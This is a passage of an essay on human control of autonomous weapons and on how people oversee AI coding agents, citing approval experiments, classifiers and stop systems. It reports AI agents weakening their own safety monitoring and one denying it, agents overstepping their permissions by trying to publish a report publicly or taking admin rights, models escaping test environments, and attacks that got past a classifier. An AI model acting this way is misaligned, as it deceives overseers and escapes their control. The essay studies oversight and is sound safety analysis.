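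Wood might answer that people can control a tool without controlling every outcome, just as someone who throws a grenade controls it without knowing where each fragment will go. This is true, but the thrower knows that fragments scatter and can decide whether to accept that risk. The soldier did not know that the rifle might move by itself, so could not weigh that risk. Like a pilot who consents in advance to Auto GCAS, the soldier who accepted the mount consented only to what they knew it could do.

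It is also unclear whose will a system extends. If a commander ordered the mounts because they follow moving targets, each mount carried out the commander's decision while taking one away from the soldier. Wood's labels fit particular people better than they fit machines, and applying them to people shifts responsibility towards the commander. The tracing condition similarly allows the responsible person to be someone far from the trigger.

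### From human control to human command

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes making the earlier decision explicit. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would set out which missions an autonomous system may carry out, under what conditions and limits, and who is responsible for each function. Before signing, the commander would work through the system's behaviour in simulation with experts on hand, with fast actions slowed down enough to think about and slow ones sped up.

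Slowed-down replays in training could help with tightly coupled equipment in particular. When a rifle mount moves for half a second on patrol, a soldier has too little time to judge the movement, but could study a replay of it for ten minutes in training. The soldier would then learn that the mount follows targets, and might reject the mount or decide never to fire a burst near civilians.

Devitt, however, cites a large body of evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and in ways that patients did not imagine. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, and that a machine cannot change its mind about an agreement. The comparison is also weaker because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk without their consent.

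Devitt holds that people are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances, are capable of acting and can foresee the consequences reasonably well. A commander who signs after receiving incomplete information does not meet these conditions. She calls a sane and well-meaning soldier a "cooked apple" if a diminished role in a complex system has taken away the soldier's awareness and ability to act. Such a soldier is not responsible, and the soldier with the mount fits this description. Responsibility would pass to a commander who knew about the tracking function and approved it for use among civilians. If the manufacturer had hidden the function from the commander too, the directive would excuse both of them, as it would have excused the crew in the first 737 MAX crash, who had never heard of the software that was moving their aircraft.

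Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They want to extend to capable machines something like mission command, a military practice in which commanders state the goal and the limits and let subordinates choose the method. Devitt has commanders authorise a set of well-defined actions. Hepworth and colleagues instead rely on training, testing and built-in constraints to keep a machine's choices within the commander's intent, without trying to predict everything it will do. They hold the military unit as a whole accountable.

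They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

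Hepworth and colleagues present the story as a success for human command, but it could equally serve as a warning. The vehicle could exceed the limit when communications failed, and the approval came after the decision. If the enemy had ambushed the vehicle on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a route that no person had chosen. A human driver who made the same choice could explain it to an inquiry and accept some of the blame, whereas a vehicle can supply a log but cannot bear any responsibility.

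Their proposal rests on the premises that a commander can express intent in a form the machine can process, that testing justifies confidence in it, and that a unit can answer for acts no member predicted. The rifle mount fits the second premise poorly, since the soldier had learned nothing from testing about its tracking function. The third premise applies even where the other arguments identify no one responsible. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the movement, the unit can still investigate the death, compensate the family and withdraw the mount. This is responsibility in the sense of liability, and it does not require anyone to have been at fault. To protect the soldier, the army would have to settle the unit's liability before the patrol, because the public can blame the nearest person within days of an accident.

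## What do these findings imply for people who oversee AI agents?

People who approve an AI agent's steps one at a time catch few of the dangerous ones. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, most of them without a new instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and 86 percent approved it. A person overseeing an agent is in a similar position to a pilot watching an autopilot, but has the large advantage that most agents can wait while the person thinks, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

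### A soldier, an agent and the drones

Some defence companies want the person wearing the display to also oversee the agent. Terrill reported in October 2026 that Dave Marra, the chief executive of Rivet, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent through the company's smart glasses, while the agent commands robots and drones. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes a helmet display shown by BAE Systems, a British defence company, which hopes it will let one fighter pilot command swarms of drones.

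These operators would be tightly coupled to the display but remote from the drones. Suppose a soldier tells the agent to search a treeline. The soldier has chosen the goal, but the agent decides which drones go, what they look at and when the search is finished. If the agent then reports that the treeline is clear, the soldier receives the report through the same glasses used to give the order, and may have nothing to compare it with.

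Marra told Defense One in 2025 that the most critical thing was to let soldiers speak to machines in ordinary language, because they have to control robots "without significant training and learning". That would make an agent easy to command without making it predictable. Fighter pilots came to trust Auto GCAS partly because training had shown them what it would do. A soldier who has learned only how to talk to an agent knows much less about how it will carry out an order, and an order in plain speech leaves more of the details to the agent.

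Rivet's arrangement is still a vision and BAE's a demonstrator, so the evidence on how well people oversee agents comes mostly from programmers.

### How people oversee coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands. Its user can approve each step before it happens (in military terms, a person "in the loop"), let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong (a person "on the loop"), or review the finished work. Many people now use the third approach. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning.

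The best figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic says people use for an average of 20 hours a week. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

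Many users set the agent to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, nearly half the users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approved some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

An earlier Anthropic study tracked how users' habits change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of unofficial notes on the same study, this share passed 40 percent among people with 750 or more sessions, and the interruption rate rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching the agent and interrupting it.

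This could be a sensible change, since someone who interrupts 9 percent of the time is watching at least sometimes. But users also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, and the interruption rate does not measure how many serious errors they caught. People who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

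In that study, the median time between a user's request and the end of the agent's turn was 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who leaves an agent alone for 45 minutes is no longer watching it in any useful sense.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A classifier now checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows or blocks it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

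### One dangerous command

The 97 percent approval rate could reflect either careful review or careless habit, because a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. Only a test with known errors can distinguish the two, and Anthropic ran its experiment for that purpose.

A research company hired professional testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through the session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier.

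| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. The testers' rate is close to the 13 percent of headset searches in which students chose correctly despite a wrong arrow. The tasks have little in common, so the match is a coincidence, but in both cases people who could have refused usually went along with the machine.

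Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But even at the start, when they had approved very little, more than four in five let the command through. Removing fatigue completely would therefore have raised the catch rate by only a few percentage points, so asking for approval less often is unlikely to fix human approval by itself.

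The testers may have cared less about the files at risk than users care about their own. They were not working on their own projects, and a command that wipes a stranger's test machine is not very frightening. Anthropic also sells the product and gains when agents run longer without interruption. Still, these effects would have to be very large to close the gap between 14 and 89 percent.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. But the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny evidently use their judgment when they understand and care about the question.

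### Review time per action

Even a careful overseer runs out of time as actions multiply. If one person gives all their attention to a group of agents, the time available is:

seconds per action = 3,600 / (number of agents × actions per agent per hour)

Suppose each agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a proper check takes a person 30 seconds.

| Agents | Actions per hour | Seconds per action | Share the person can check properly |
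|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 7,200 | 0.5 | 1.7% |

If 20 agents together take 7,200 actions an hour, the overseer has half a second for each, about as long as a soldier has when a motorised rifle mount swings. Nobody can exercise judgment that often, so a log of the approvals would show only that someone pressed a button each time.

If the person sees only the most serious 1 percent of actions, they have 72 decisions an hour to make for the 20 agents, or 50 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a command and look up what it would affect. The difficult part is then selecting the 1 percent, whether a person or a system does it. If the selection leaves out a dangerous action, the overseer never sees it, just as a soldier may never notice an armed man whom the helmet display did not mark with a box.

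Employers also create most of the time pressure. A Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming cannot get more time to decide, but a company chooses how many agents each employee oversees. An employer who assigns 20 agents to one person and then blames that person for missing a bad command has created a moral crumple zone.

### What agents share with autopilots

The A320 crew at Bangalore lost track of an autopilot that changed its mode without a direct command. Agents can also change their method without being told to when their first attempt fails. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The agent was still pursuing the user's goal, but its new method would have leaked the report. A classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

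In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A user who checked only that billing access worked would not have noticed the extra permissions until someone misused them.

An agent's written summary poses the same problem as the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen, because a correct one and a wrong one look alike. If the agent writes that all tests passed, an overseer who reads only that sentence has accepted the claim without checking the test results. The better the agent usually is, the more reasonable it seems to skip that check, and the less practice the overseer gets in finding errors.

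People who oversee agents also get less physical feedback than pilots or drivers. A driver who shares the wheel with automation can feel it turn, but someone whose agent is about to delete a database has to rely on a message. Pilots' experience shows that people easily miss small messages about changes they did not ask for.

### An agent can wait, and can also explain itself

Someone who distrusts a coding agent can usually leave it paused with no consequence except delay, whereas a pilot who distrusts the autopilot must still fly the aircraft. Many of the agent's actions are also reversible, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. When overseers can pause an agent and undo its actions, the second and fourth of the four conditions are much easier to meet than in a cockpit.

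In an analysis of real sessions, Anthropic had a model rate the harm of actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can fully reverse, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A scale like this is a reasonable guide to which actions should wait for a person. Drones commanded by an agent would be hard to rate on it, because a drone on a search can often wait or turn back, but nobody can undo a strike.

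Agents can also answer questions about what they did and why, which the autopilots at Bangalore and on the 737-300 could not. These answers may not resolve the pilots' old complaint that automation hides its reasons, because they can be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied doing so. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), this happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

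An agent's account of its own behaviour therefore cannot meet the third condition, which requires evidence independent of the machine. OpenAI must have had other evidence to know that the agent's denial was false. A person overseeing 20 agents without a separate record of their actions would have had only the denial.

### What the evidence favours

The most dependable remedy is to limit an agent's authority, because the limits work even if nobody is paying attention. An agent with only read-only access to a database cannot delete it. But the limits have to hold against a system that tries many routes to its goal. OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access, yet one of them gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation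 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now has teams of models try to break out of its test environments, but it does not claim that escape is impossible.

Asking an agent to show its plan before it starts also seems worthwhile, since people often reject these plans. But a plan cannot cover everything. The agent that tried to publish a report would presumably have listed "upload the report to the internal drive", and most users would have approved. A plan is most useful when something also checks whether the agent departs from it and alerts a person if it does.

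Anthropic's classifier is a good example of how to gather independent evidence. It checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there, and it checks the state of the files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. These facts come from the system the agent is about to change, rather than from the agent. A request for human approval could show the same facts, for instance that a command would publish 40 files to a site anyone can read. That would probably help more than showing the command's text alone, but Anthropic's experiment compared people with software, so it does not show how much a better request would raise the 13.6 percent.

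People should then be asked to make only a few decisions, all of them serious. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. The testers' poor results early in a session suggest that making requests rare won't be enough to make people careful. Someone who gets five requests a day also needs time to review them, a readable statement of the consequences of each, and a manager who doesn't mind when they refuse one.

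An organisation can find out whether its overseers are careful by repeating the experiment on them. It could occasionally replace a real request with a harmless fake that looks dangerous, and count how often overseers refuse it. Without such tests, it may not learn how often they miss dangerous requests until one causes an accident. Employees may dislike the tests, and would need to know about them.

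### A stop that works

OpenAI has built the most fully described system for stopping agents from outside. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job on the company's research computers that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It keeps working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, output stops. An aircraft could not use that last rule, because stopping is not safe in the air. MCAS kept moving the stabilizer in response to one broken sensor, whereas a research job that halts because of a fault loses only computing time.

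OpenAI had a practical reason to build a stop button for its AIs. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) refers to an earlier alert that failed to trigger the expected stop. A stop button is of little use if nobody has tested the steps between the alarm and the button.

Those steps can take much longer than the stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The staff then had to decide what to do. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in half an hour and only three or four more in the final 35 seconds, so shortening the 35 seconds would barely matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a later stage of the same effort. By then, a model that reached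 the internet during research triggered an automatic pause, so no person has to start the pause, at least for that kind of breach.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The Ethiopian crew cut off the motor that MCAS was using, but they still had to fight the stabilizer, which MCAS had already moved. If an agent has published a password, someone still has to change the password after halting the agent. A test of the stop should therefore also cover restoring the files, cancelling the agent's access and finding out what it sent and where.

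Coverage is another weak point. Control Room serves OpenAI's research computers. For outside companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models, *Misalignment monitoring* describes less even coverage. The system can stop some conversations automatically, can only send an alert about others, and does not cover a third type of request. Which applies depends on technical choices about how the developer's software connects. A developer could easily believe that the agent has an automatic stop when it has only an alarm, much as a pilot can be mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in.

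Developers could also train the model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that behaved this way would have reported the failed upload and stopped. But this behaviour depends on the model reading its instructions correctly, and OpenAI's agents misread theirs. An outside stop doesn't depend on that, so the two measures work better together than alone.

### Should software replace human approval?

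The case for replacing human approval with an automatic check is strong. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on. People also switch off approval requests that annoy them, so the realistic alternative to an automatic check is often no check. Keeping human approval alongside the classifier adds little. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. The testers did even worse on those 116 than on the rest, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also hard for people to recognise.

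Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions succeeded. But only about 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

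Automatic checks are not prohibitively expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. Hiring people to review the same actions would surely cost far more.

Running more commands could cancel out the classifier's advantage. People let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, nearly eight times the classifier's 11 percent. If agents without approval requests ran eight times as many commands, with the same proportion of dangerous ones, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic found that teams using auto mode completed only about 25 percent more code changes. But a person who used to approve one agent's steps and now runs 20 agents overnight could quickly exceed an eightfold increase.

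A more basic objection is that a classifier can do only part of a good overseer's job. It can recognise a command that would destroy a database, but it is much less suited to judging whether a project is worth doing or whether an agent has honestly met a vague request. Monitoring software can also fail along with the system it watches. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, so somebody has to check that the monitoring is still running, using evidence that the agents cannot alter.

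Removing the approval step doesn't remove responsibility for what an agent does. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments. Holding the company that built and ran the agents responsible is fairer than blaming an employee who approved a step they should have rejected.

For routine coding, the evidence supports letting software check individual steps while people set the limits, judge the plans and decide on the few irreversible actions. Anthropic already lets organisations add their own list of actions that the classifier must never approve. Writing this list is the kind of human control that Wood places in the policy loop, and people have time to think while they do it.

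The argument is harder to apply to Rivet's soldier. It depends on the measured result that software recognises dangerous commands far better than people do, and nobody has published a comparable result for recognising an enemy through smart glasses. Until someone does, an army could not use the coding experiment to justify letting an agent's drones attack without a soldier's approval. But a soldier who approves strikes as readily as the testers approved commands would not be much of a safeguard, so the army would have to test the soldier as well.
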